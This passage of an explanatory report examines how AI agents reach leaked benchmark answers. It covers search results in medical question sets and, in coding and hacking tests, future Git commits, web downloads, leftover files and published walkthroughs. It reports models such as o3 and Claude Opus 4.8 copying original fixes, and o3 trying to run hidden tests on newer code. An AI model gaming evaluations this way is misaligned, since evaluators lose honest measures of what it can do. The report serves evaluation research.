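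New questions seem to leak much less. *JFinBench* (2026) uses questions from the latest Japanese financial certification exams. In its runs with tools, it reports only 8 attempts, or 0.07%, in which the answer appeared in a search result and the model submitted the same answer. The language model that checked the transcripts may have missed answers in the middle of long pages, because it saw only the first 1,500 and last 500 characters of each tool output.

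## What a model does once the answer appears

A count of leaked pages shows how often an agent could have copied an answer. Researchers have to follow the rest of the run to see what the agent did with that answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, the June 2026 study behind the medical figures above, Yongjie Wang and colleagues gave Tongyi Deep Research 6,803 questions from six benchmarks and compared its answers before and after each leak.

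Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, where two of the researchers work, built the agent. According to the lab's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), each turn consists of reasoning, an action such as a search or page visit, and the result. In the medical study, the agent took about 6 turns per question on the easier benchmarks and up to 16 on MedMCQA.

Wang and colleagues chose this agent because it is cheap and they could see every query, page and reasoning step. They could see much less with commercial agents. The turn-by-turn results come from one agent working on one group of subjects, and an agent with a different search tool or training may behave differently.

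In one run, the agent was reasoning through a clinical case from MedQA when it opened a page on Chegg, a homework-help site, that contained the question and its answer. The agent then dropped its own reasoning and used the answer on the page. Such pages sometimes list the options in a different order from the test, so an agent may first pick the wrong option and correct itself a turn or two later.

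### Detecting the three types of leak

The researchers checked each address in the search results against a list of suspicious patterns to detect benchmark metadata leakage, the mildest of the study's three types of leakage. The list included benchmark names such as "medqa", sites such as GitHub and the flashcard site Quizlet, and the words "question", "quiz" and "test". In medicine, an address containing "test" may lead to a page about blood tests.

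In question-context leakage, the page has the question's wording or source but not the answer. To measure it, a program finds the longest unbroken stretch of text that the page and the question share, then divides its length by the length of the question. If a 400-character question shares a 300-character stretch with the page, the overlap is 0.75. This works well for copies of the question but less well for the article behind a question, because a question writer who paraphrased the article will have left few long stretches in common.

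The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge whether a page was a case of explicit answer leakage. They told it to count a page only if it contained long verbatim passages of the question and gave the correct answer alongside them. They excluded similar cases with a different patient age or laboratory value, as well as medical guidelines from which the agent could deduce the answer.

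The researchers checked the judge against human labels on two benchmarks. On the first 160 questions of Medbullets, a set of practice questions for US medical licensing exams, every leak the judge reported was real (100% precision), but it missed one real leak in six (83.3% recall). It reported only 10 leaks on the whole benchmark, so the recall figure is based on a dozen real leaks at most. On MedQA, people reviewed only the leaks the judge had reported, so its recall there is unknown. Its precision was 94.85%, or about 37 of 39.

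### One turn later

For each leak, the researchers compared the agent's answer at that turn with its answer at the next. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after, with the number of leaks in brackets. The study used the medical parts of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The researchers left out the shorter half of the MMLU and MedMCQA questions because these were more likely to test simple recall.

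| Benchmark | Suspicious address in the results | Page with the question only | Page with question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 48.4% → 30.9% (834) | 4.5% → 22.7% (44) | 7.7% → 89.7% (39) |
| MMLU | 52.7% → 36.9% (431) | 18.5% → 48.1% (27) | 17.9% → 82.1% (56) |
| MedMCQA | 27.7% → 16.6% (7,543) | 14.2% → 25.7% (569) | 19.2% → 79.5% (769) |
| MedXpertQA | 7.1% → 6.2% (3,031) | 0% → 0% (1) | 8.0% → 48.0% (25) |
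| HLE | 9.9% → 7.8% (192) | 0% → 0% (6) | 20.0% → 100% (5) |
| Medbullets | 25.3% → 16.2% (296) | 0% → 11.1% (18) | 0% → 80.0% (10) |

On MedQA, the agent had the right answer at 3 of the 39 turns with an explicit leak, and at 35 of the turns that followed. The researchers counted a turn as wrong if the agent had not yet stated any answer. With search switched off, the same agent got 89% of MedQA right, so at most of those 36 "wrong" turns it had probably just not answered yet. The jump therefore shows how quickly the agent settles on a leaked answer, but is little evidence of how many of these questions it would otherwise have missed.

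The same counting rule probably explains why accuracy fell after a suspicious address appeared. After a search, the agent often opens pages without stating an answer, and that turn counts as wrong. A list of addresses is unlikely to make an agent abandon a correct answer, but there is no sign that these addresses helped.

MedXpertQA is a better test of how much a leaked answer helps, because its questions are hard and each has ten options. One turn after an explicit leak, the agent was right less than half the time. By the end of the run, it was right on 17 of the 23 leaked questions (74%), compared with 41% across the whole benchmark. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which gives accuracy after a leak as over 95% regardless of difficulty. On MedQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, final accuracy on the leaked questions was between 95% and 98%.

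Pages that contained the question but not the answer had mixed effects. Accuracy rose on the next turn on four benchmarks, but the agent's final accuracy on these questions was fairly low. On MedMCQA, it got 62% of them right, compared with 84% of the questions for which the strongest sign of a leak was a suspicious web address. The researchers suggest that pages with only the question give the agent partial or misleading hints. These questions may also have been harder, and the agent may have found the pages because it had to keep searching.

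### How much sooner the right answer comes

To look beyond the next turn, Wang and colleagues used survival analysis, a set of methods medical researchers use to study how long it takes for an event to happen to a patient. Here, the event is the agent reaching a correct answer, and time is measured in turns.

The basic quantity is the hazard, which Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) define in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* as the rate at which events are expected in the next small interval of time, among those who have not had the event yet. For the agent, this is roughly the chance that a run without a correct answer so far gets one on the next turn. A hazard ratio compares this rate between two groups. *Treatment effect measures for culture conversion endpoints in phase IIb tuberculosis treatment* applies it to a welcome event, when a patient stops testing positive for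 tuberculosis. If the hazard ratio for a new drug is 2, a patient who is still positive on a given day is twice as likely to turn negative as a similar patient in the control group.

The medical study used a Cox model, the standard way to estimate hazard ratios:

hazard at turn t = baseline hazard at turn t × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

Each x stands for one type of leak. It is 0 until that type occurs in the run and 1 from then on, and the hazard ratio for the type is exp(β). *Immortal time bias for life-long conditions in retrospective observational studies* describes the same approach for patients diagnosed partway through a study, who count as undiagnosed until then. A longer run gives the agent more chances to encounter a leak, so counting the whole run as leaked would include the turns before the leak and make leaks look slower to help than they are.

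For explicit answers, the hazard ratio ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across benchmarks. On MedQA it was 4.2, which means that if a run without a correct answer has a 5% chance of reaching one on the next turn, that chance rises to about 20%. The most precise estimate is 2.27 for MedMCQA, which had 769 leaks (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 2.53). The ratio for Medbullets was 2.20, but its interval just includes 1, which would mean no effect.

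The highest ratio, 8.92 on HLE, is the least reliable. It comes from five turns in three questions, and its confidence interval is 2.46 to 32.35. *Survival Analysis Part III*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends at least ten events for each factor in the model. The agent gave 37 correct answers in the 149 HLE runs, which is enough for three factors by that rule, but no more than three of those answers could have followed an explicit leak. The result is good evidence that a leak helps, but it gives a very poor estimate of how much.

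For suspicious addresses, the ratio was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks. It was lowest on MMLU, at 0.45, meaning the agent was less than half as likely to reach the right answer on the turn after seeing such an address. Question difficulty is a likelier explanation than any effect of the addresses themselves. The agent solves easy questions within a few turns and those runs drop out of the comparison, so the runs that last long enough to turn up suspicious addresses tend to be about harder questions.

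Bartlett and colleagues show that a similar problem arises even in randomized trials, because the people most at risk have the event first and the remaining groups are no longer comparable. In the medical study, nobody assigned the leaks at random. The same bias may have made the ratios for explicit answers too low, if the agent tended to find those answers on questions it was struggling with.

### Planting a right or a wrong answer

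An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting the answer. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) used 135 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They ran three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on every question under three conditions. In the first, the models could retrieve only the ordinary passages. In the second, one passage had an added sentence that gave the correct answer. In the third, the added sentence gave a wrong answer of the same type and about the same length.

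The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct sentence than with the wrong one. They were following the planted answer, since the questions and passages were otherwise identical and both versions included an extra sentence. But the difference combines the help from a right answer with the harm from a wrong one, so it doesn't measure how much a real leak adds to a score. The experiment also can't show how often leaks happen outside the laboratory.

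Luo and Peng then split the answer between two sources, one linking the question to a meaningless code and the other linking the code to the answer. The two models they tested this way still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. Luo and Peng also tried a simple detector, which scored a run highly if a single source contained most of the words in both the question and the model's answer. It did worse than chance at distinguishing runs that had used the split answer from successful runs that had not. The judge in the medical study also looked for the question and answer side by side, so it would probably miss this kind of leak too.

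### From a suspicious address to the answer

Within a run, one type of leak often leads to another. After the first suspicious address, Tongyi Deep Research was more likely to reach a page with the question and answer than a page with the question alone. This tendency was strongest on MMLU and MedMCQA. On HLE, few suspicious addresses led to another leak.

Finding the question's wording made the agent more likely to find the answer later, with hazard ratios between 2.5 and 6.7 on four benchmarks. HLE had too few cases to tell. In total, the agent opened a page with only the question for 359 of the 6,803 questions, and for 214 of those (60%) it also opened a page with the answer. It opened a page with the answer for 14% of the other questions with a suspicious address. A search query close enough to the question's wording to find one copy will probably find others, and some of those will include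 the answer.

But most suspicious addresses did not lead the agent to the question and answer. The next table compares the share of questions with a suspicious address to the share for which the agent retrieved both.

| Benchmark | Suspicious address | Question and answer retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 31.5% (401 of 1,273) | 2.7% (34) |
| MMLU | 29.8% (162 of 544) | 7.7% (42) |
| MedMCQA | 74.5% (1,556 of 2,089) | 24.3% (507) |
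| MedXpertQA | 40.6% (994 of 2,450) | 0.9% (23) |
| HLE | 48.3% (72 of 149) | 2.0% (3) |
| Medbullets | 31.9% (95 of 298) | 3.0% (9) |

Across all six benchmarks, the agent retrieved an explicit answer for 618 of the 3,280 questions with a suspicious address, or 19%. An evaluator who relied on addresses alone would have put the leaked share on MedXpertQA at 41% instead of about 1%. A fixed correction would not work, because the share of flagged questions with a real leak differs too much between benchmarks, at one in three on MedMCQA and one in 43 on MedXpertQA.

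Suspicious addresses are no better for estimating how much leaks raise the score. Wang and colleagues compared the agent's accuracy on questions flagged for a suspicious address with its accuracy on the rest, assuming that the two groups were equally difficult. The agent did better on the flagged questions in four benchmarks and worse in two. On MedMCQA, it got 86.1% of the flagged questions right and 90.2% of the others. Yet a third of the flagged questions had explicit leaks, and the agent got 95% of those right. The flagged questions must therefore have been harder for it, so the assumption fails at least on MedMCQA.

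Han and colleagues at Scale AI used a narrower check of page addresses, which didn't cover the text of the pages either. They recommended searching the retrieved text for the exact wording of test questions, and having language models and people read the transcripts.

The medical study can't show how many leaks an address check misses, because its breakdown by question assumes that a suspicious address came before every leaked page.

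*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) has a stricter rule for its audit of agent benchmarks. Its researchers treated search hits, overlapping text and automatic flags in transcripts as leads, and confirmed a leak only after one of them had read the original source and checked that it concerned the right benchmark and version.

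## Answers reached through a terminal

The checks on search results described so far work only when the model has a search tool. Coding and security tests usually give the model a terminal instead. Even without an internet connection, the model can use a terminal to open files that no search engine has indexed.

### How a coding task comes with its answer

Researchers build many coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, by restoring a public project's code to just before programmers fixed a bug. The model can't see the tests that check its repair, which are usually the ones the programmers wrote for the original fix. But that fix still exists, often in several places.

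The most obvious place to find an answer is the internet. The model can identify the project it is working on, so it can go to the project's GitHub page and download the current version of the file it is supposed to repair.

It can also install a later release of the project, whose source code includes the fix. That release may be available through the installer that fetches the software the project depends on.

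Cutting the internet connection doesn't help if the fix is already on the machine. Most projects record their changes with Git, which stores a snapshot of the code at each change (a commit) along with the programmer's explanation. Returning the code to an earlier version does not delete the later snapshots. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that they can stay in storage until somebody clears them out, even when no branch or label leads to them. A model that looks through the project's history may find the commit that fixed the bug it was asked to fix.

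Some answers are in files that somebody forgot to remove. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents, describes a model that copied finished code from a folder left over from an earlier build. On another task, a model recovered the missing code from a second copy of the source and then fixed the errors this caused. *Avalon-M1* (2026), also about training, reports several environments where the agent could open the hidden tests. In one set of coding tasks, 11 of the 19 full scores came from network downloads.

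### What CAISI found in its own logs

In November 2025, CAISI published a review of transcripts from tests it had already run for other purposes. On Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges, it found four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which the model had solved the challenge with a published solution. In one of them, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs, searched them for text in the format of that competition's flags, and submitted the match. Agents had also found a flag accidentally left in a task's configuration file, which they could do without an internet connection.

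CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with internet access left on. It found two successful solutions based on newer code, both by o3. In one run, o3 wrote that it would download the original fix for "a lesson". Claude Opus 4 looked at some later commits in the project history, including one that changed tests related to the bug it was working on, but CAISI found no case where it read the fix itself.

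Hamin and Edelman report these cases in 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. The second figure is an average over five models, four of which had no cases. The fifth, o3, had two cases in 498 runs, or 0.4%.

CAISI calls the percentages lower bounds because it used a language model to search the transcripts, and the model may have missed some cases. People then confirmed each successful case, which removed false alarms but could not recover the missed ones. The percentages also leave out failed attempts, which CAISI found to be much more common. For example, o3 tried to make the hidden tests run on a newer version of the code than the one it was supposed to repair, but this never worked.

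These shares would be small even if CAISI's search missed several cases for each one it found. Tests of newer models have produced far larger shares.

### The history leak in SWE-bench Verified

The leak through project history became public in 2025, when Jacob Kahn reported it on SWE-bench's GitHub page. A blog post that year was titled "Claude 4 hacked SWE-bench by peeking at future commits". Members of the SWE-bench team replied that their code to hide later history had turned out not to work. They said only recent models seemed to have exploited the leak, in a small fraction of runs, though they had made only a quick search at that point.

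The team then removed the later history from the environments it distributes and did further cleaning in early 2026, according to Jain in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post by the coding-tool company Cursor. Evaluators who had already downloaded the old environments, including Cursor, did not get the fix.

In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) published a check of the solutions that developers had submitted to its leaderboards. A program removed the comments and tested whether each solution contained the original fix word for word. On SWE-bench Verified, submissions matched the original fix on an average of 6.7% of tasks, or about 34 of 500, and the highest rate was 13%. One submission matched on about 3% of the 500 tasks, though its rate appeared to be 78.7% because its developers had uploaded predictions for far more tasks.

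This result rules out wholesale copying in the submissions, but it can't show how often models used the leak. If a fix changes one line, a model may write the same line independently or remember it from training. Conversely, if a model reads the fix and then renames a variable, its submission would pass as original.

The model IQuest-Coder-V1 shows how much the leak can change a score. Its developer, IQuestLab, first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* reports that the developer had used outdated environments in which the model could see later commits. A new run in the official environment gave 76.2%, the score now listed on the developer's project page, *IQuest Coder V1*.

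The 5.2-point difference is 26 tasks, or about 6% of those the model had passed. The model may have copied many more than 26 fixes. If it had copied 100 and could have written 74 of them itself, it would have lost the same 26 tasks.

Removing the history doesn't address training contamination, which was OpenAI's reason for giving up SWE-bench Verified. The test has also become so easy that it no longer separates the best models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists a top score of 97.0% as of September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

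### Datacurve's figures for Claude

SWE-bench Pro, the intended successor, had the same leak. Scale AI built its 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and the environments again included the projects' later history. The developer Poolside reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that all four agent tests it used leaked fixes to some degree, through project history or web search.

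In May 2026, the startup Datacurve reported that 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes on SWE-bench Pro and 25% of Claude Opus 4.6's came from reading the fix in the project history. News coverage repeated the figures widely. Datacurve had an interest in showing that SWE-bench Pro was unreliable, because it sells training data for coding models and released the figures together with its own benchmark, DeepSWE.

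Accounts of the finding differ on what the percentages measure. VentureBeat reports them as shares of passes and adds that both models had copied in more than 12% of the runs Datacurve reviewed. Shi (2026), a founding engineer at Datacurve, said in the conference talk *DeepSWE* that the models tried to recover the fix 25% and 18% "of the time".

The larger figures must be shares of passes, because if the 25% for Opus 4.6 were a share of all runs, it would contradict the 12%. If Opus 4.6 copied in 12% of its runs and those runs made up 25% of its passes, it passed about 48% of its runs. This is plausible, since Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.6 on the test is 53.4%. The same calculation gives about 67% for Opus 4.7.

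Datacurve drew a small random sample of 30 tasks and ran each model three times on each, which makes about 90 runs per model and around 11 cases of copying. A language model classified the runs without human review, but Datacurve published its transcripts, so others can check them. It found no copying from history by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and a rate of around 1% for the Gemini models.

Copying in 12% of runs could have added at most 12 points to the score. Two other evaluations suggest that the true gain for Opus 4.6 was much smaller. When Jain blocked access to the project history and most of the internet, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro fell by less than 1 point. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with the history hidden and GitHub blocked. That is higher than Anthropic's figure, though the two organizations used different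 agent programs.

Datacurve's finding is therefore a credible rough measure of how often Opus 4.6 copied a fix, but not of how much copying raised its score. The model may have copied fixes it could have written anyway, or it may have copied less often in Cursor's setup. Jain did not publish an audit of Opus 4.6's transcripts, so there is no way to tell which.

Copying can make comparisons between models unfair even when it adds little to a score. CAISI notes that a loophole effectively penalizes models that follow the intent of the instructions. In Datacurve's sample, those would be the GPT models.

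### Open and closed environments

These tests have no sensible without-tools score (N). A model without a terminal can't open the project's files, run its tests or connect to the system it is supposed to break into. An evaluator could paste some of the code into the prompt, but finding the right code is a large part of the task. Without N, nobody can calculate a tool gap or the honest part of it.

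The leakage gain, W − B, does not depend on N. An evaluator can measure it by running the same model in an open environment, where it can reach the fix, and a closed one, where it can't. Jain did this with SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. The table shows the share of tasks passed.

| Test | Model | Open | Closed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
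| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

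Cursor has its own private benchmark to promote, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest score drop on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Composer 2.5 was ninth in the open environment and last in the closed one, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth.

Jain also had a language model read all 731 SWE-bench Pro transcripts of Opus 4.8, without telling it which runs had passed. In 57% of them, Opus 4.8 had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost exactly. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project history. A count limited to project history, like Datacurve's, would have missed most of the copying.

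In one run on SWE-bench Multilingual, an agent was asked to fix a 2019 bug in a program called jq, but the copy of jq on its machine already included the repair. The agent failed to reproduce the bug, concluded that somebody had already fixed it, and went looking for the fix.

According to the audit, Opus 4.8 copied the fix in 63% of its passes on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55% of all tasks. Closing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. If the whole drop came from those tasks, the model could still pass about three quarters of them without access to the fix.

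Scale AI got a similar result when it revised the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model had copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of them, or about two thirds. The other 114 are equivalent to 15.6 points on the full test.

Some of those 114 may be bad luck, because a model that passes a task once can fail it the next time even with the same access. An evaluator can better judge the size of this effect by also counting failures that became passes. Dan and colleagues note that in SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same test, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

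Part of the drop may also come from unfair tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. One common fault is a hidden test that requires details from the original fix that the task description never mentions. A model that copies the fix passes, while a model that writes its own correct fix may fail. Closing the environment then lowers the score even if the model can fix the bug.

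Scale AI's revised version has 642 tasks after engineers repaired or removed the faulty ones. In the closed environment, Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the tasks. With the network open, it had contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. Since no score can exceed 100%, those downloads could have added at most 0.6 points.

### Why the difference varies

The gain from leaked answers depends on the instructions as well as the model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tested four Qwen models on SWE-bench Pro and found that explicit instructions about using Git raised the scores of all four. It treats scores from environments without the later Git history as the better estimate of how well a model repairs code. Jain likewise saw more attempts to find the fix after telling models to keep working without stopping.

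Models may look for an existing fix even when none is available. Gui gave eight models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including Linux, in a sandbox with no internet connection and no later history. Nearly all the models still tried to download the fix, search the history for it or look around the machine for a newer copy of the code. GLM-5.3-flash remembered that a fix existed and tried to fetch it. After every attempt failed, it worked out a repair from the code.

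Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same tasks as a baseline and found no such attempts, apart from a routine look at installed packages. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But the same model copied more than half of its passing solutions in Jain's open environment. Gui's runs used a read-only planning mode and tasks from outside the public benchmarks, and either difference might explain the contrast. Good behaviour in a closed environment is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in an open one.

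Evaluators also define "closed" differently. The Center for AI Safety blocked a short list of GitHub addresses, so a model could still have found a fix elsewhere. Jain blocked everything except sites for installing software, some of which may offer newer versions of the projects under test. Both setups could leave some leakage in the closed score, making the difference between open and closed scores too small. Jain's setup also blocked ordinary documentation, which a programmer would be free to read, and that would make the difference too large.

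The open and closed runs also have to use the same agent program. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, the small model GPT-5.4 nano passed 37.4% of SWE-bench Pro with a basic terminal program and 52.1% with OpenAI's own Codex. Both runs had the same protections against leaks. The 14.7-point difference is slightly larger than the one Jain found for Opus 4.8 after closing the environment. Subtracting one organization's closed score from another's open score could therefore produce a large apparent leakage gain even if no model had copied anything.

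## Whether a large gap points to leakage

Outsiders usually see only a model's two published scores, without transcripts or a re-run with the leaks removed. The gap between the scores would still be a useful warning sign if it tended to grow with the leaked share. The medical study by Wang and colleagues allows a direct check, because it reports both the gap and the leaked share for one agent on six benchmarks.

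### Gap and leaked share on six benchmarks

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* reports the accuracy of Tongyi Deep Research with web search off and on. The table compares the gap in accuracy with the leaked share, which here means the share of questions where the agent retrieved the question and its answer together. The gaps come from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Search off | Search on | Tool gap (points) | Leaked share |
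|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.4% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| HLE (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| MMLU | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |

MedMCQA has the largest gap and the largest leaked share. MedXpertQA has the second-largest gap, similar to MedMCQA's, but the smallest leaked share, about 1/26 of MedMCQA's. The rank correlation between gap and leaked share is 0.03, where 1 would mean that the benchmarks come in the same order on both and 0 that the orders are unrelated. Six benchmarks are too few to rule out a relationship.

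The 23 leaked questions make up 0.9% of MedXpertQA, so leaks can explain at most 0.9 points of its 12.2-point gap. The agent got only 17 of them right, which lowers the limit to 0.7 points. Unless the researchers missed many leaks, nearly all of the gap came from something else, most likely ordinary research.

For MedMCQA, the limit doesn't help because the leaked share is larger than the whole gap, but a rough estimate is still possible. The agent got 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. If it would also have got 85% of the leaked questions right without the leaks, the leaks added about 2.4 points. But the leaked questions may have been harder. When the agent found a copy of a question without the answer, it was right only 62% of the time. If it would have got the same share of the leaked questions right without the leaks, the leaks added about 8 points. On these assumptions,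 leakage accounts for between a sixth and just over half of the gap.

On the HLE questions, search raised the number of correct answers from 23 to 37, and at most three of the 14 extra answers came from leaks. The study's figure of "up to 4%" apparently comes from a comparison that would give −2.9 points on MedMCQA. That result would imply that leaks lowered the score on the benchmark where the agent found the most answers.

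The gap can also be small when many answers leak. Gemini Deep Research, which found leaked answers to 60 of 100 MedQA questions, had a gap of only 2 points because it scored 97% without search. Step Deep Research had a gap of 1 point on the same questions, with 9 leaks.

### Twelve published pairs for Humanity's Last Exam

Judging whether a gap is unusually large requires comparing it with other gaps. The table lists 12 pairs of HLE scores from 2025 and 2026, ordered by the score without tools. The fifth column is the gap divided by the share of questions the model missed without tools. A dash marks a value missing from the source.

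| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap (points) | Gap as share of missed questions | Questions | Tools and blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma 26B | 11.0% | 11.9% | 0.9 | 1% | — | Search |
| GPT-5 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 10.4 | 14% | Full set | — |
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% | Full set | Web access |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.1% | 50.2% | 20.1 | 29% | Full set | — |
| GLM-5 | 30.5% | 50.4% | 19.9 | 29% | Probably text-only | — |
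| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 43.2% | 12.4 | 18% | Full set | — |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% | Full set | — |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% | — | — |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 | 22% | Full set | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 58.0% | 13.5 | 24% | Full set | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 | 19% | Full set | Search, page fetching, code; blocklist |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% | Full set | Search, page fetching, code; blocklist |

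The Opus 5 pair comes from Anthropic's system card for that model, and the Mythos Preview pair comes from a summary of its system card. Kimi (2026), Moonshot AI's launch post for Kimi K3, lists the scores of K3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi's earlier post on the K2 Thinking model quotes OpenAI's scores for GPT-5, and Wang and colleagues quote the pair for Grok 4. The other pairs are developers' figures copied by two online trackers. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* covers DeepSeek and DiffusionGemma. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE Full* covers Kimi K2.5 and Opus 4.5, and its *Reasoning & General on HLE* covers GLM-5.

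The gaps range from 0.9 to 20.1 points, partly because models start from different scores. Opus 4.5 gained 12.4 points and Mythos Preview gained 7.9, but each gain equals about 18% of the questions the model missed without tools.

That correction assumes a model could reach 100% without leaked answers, which is doubtful for HLE because some of its official answers are wrong. If the highest score possible without leaked answers were 85%, Opus 4.5 would have gained 23% of the remaining points and Mythos Preview 28%. A low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain. DiffusionGemma had the most room to improve but gained less than a point, perhaps because it makes poor use of search.

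### Why the raw differences mislead

The two scores in a pair may not cover the same questions. HLE has 2,500 questions, of which about 2,160 contain no images, and some developers test only on those. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes other leaderboards for often mixing scores from the two sets. GPT-5's official scores on the full set give a gap of 10.4 points. When Moonshot tested GPT-5 with tools on the text-only questions, it scored 41.7%. Subtracting the official full-set score without tools, 24.8%, would give a gap of 16.9 points.

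Thinking time can differ too. Moonshot capped K2 Thinking at 96,000 reasoning tokens without tools. With tools, it allowed 120 steps of up to 48,000 reasoning tokens each, a total limit 60 times as high. All Things How reports that Claude Opus 4.7's HLE score rose from 43.0% at the lowest effort setting to 55.4% at the second-highest, a 12.4-point difference that is as large as many of the tool gaps in the table.

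Even the gap for a single model varies between reports. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives scores of 56.5% and 63.9%, a gap of 7.4 points. Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 gives a gap of 6.0 points, and Kimi's table gives 9.7.

A fairer comparison uses models that score similarly without tools. Four models in the table scored between 40% and 45% without them, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in Google DeepMind's earlier comparison. The six gaps are 7.0, 10.8, 12.5, 13.1, 13.5 and 17.3 points, and average 12.4. The largest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is unremarkable for the highest of six values. Even a much larger gap could have come from the test setup, because the six models did not have the same tools, questions and token limits.

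### A large gap that mostly survived a block

K2 Thinking had a larger gap than any model in the table, and Moonshot itself measured part of the leakage. The model scored 51.3% on HLE with tools when it could open Hugging Face, and 44.9% when Moonshot blocked the site. Moonshot reported the lower score as its official result.

*Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 22.3% without tools. The gap was therefore about 29.0 points with Hugging Face available and 22.6 without it. Both gaps are approximate because the two testers may have used different questions, but Moonshot measured the 6.4-point drop itself.

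If the whole drop came from leaked answers, the model must have found them for at least 6.4% of the questions. The drop is more than ten times the half point estimated from Scale AI's 2025 experiment, so in this case a large gap did go with substantial leakage. But more than three quarters of the gap remained after the block. Some of that may come from copies on other sites, but the size of the gap doesn't show how much.

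### Comparing the same questions

Evaluators can get more out of the two runs by comparing them question by question. McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the questions on which both runs agree and uses only the ones that changed:

test statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of questions the model got right only with tools, and c is the number it got right only without them. If tools made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

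The same gap can therefore be strong or weak evidence of a real gain. On the 149 HLE questions, Tongyi Deep Research answered 14 more correctly with search than without it. If 17 answers went from wrong to right and 3 went from right to wrong, the statistic is 9.8, and the gain is unlikely to be luck. If 34 went from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the statistic is 3.6, and the gain could be luck.

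However, a significant result doesn't show where the gain came from. In the chemistry test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 got 97 questions right only with the simulator and 14 only without it. This gives a statistic of 62, even though the model had no search tool for finding the answers online.

McNemar's test is more useful when the two runs differ only in whether the model can access the leak. In the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, blocking the leaks turned 186 passes into failures and 15 failures into passes, which gives a statistic of 145. The model had its other tools in both runs, so the change suggests that it had been relying on the blocked material.

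Paired results also show how precise a gap is. Suppose a model takes the full exam once in each setting and gets 300 questions right only with tools and 100 right only without them. The gap is 8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. If the gaps for Opus 5 and Mythos Preview had margins of that size, the half-point difference between them would be too small to distinguish from chance.

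A paired test of tool use needs the same model's results on each question with and without tools, which developers rarely publish. Stanford's AIMS Lab has collected question-by-question HLE results for 19 systems on 1,792 questions, but 61% of the possible entries are missing.

### Public questions against private ones

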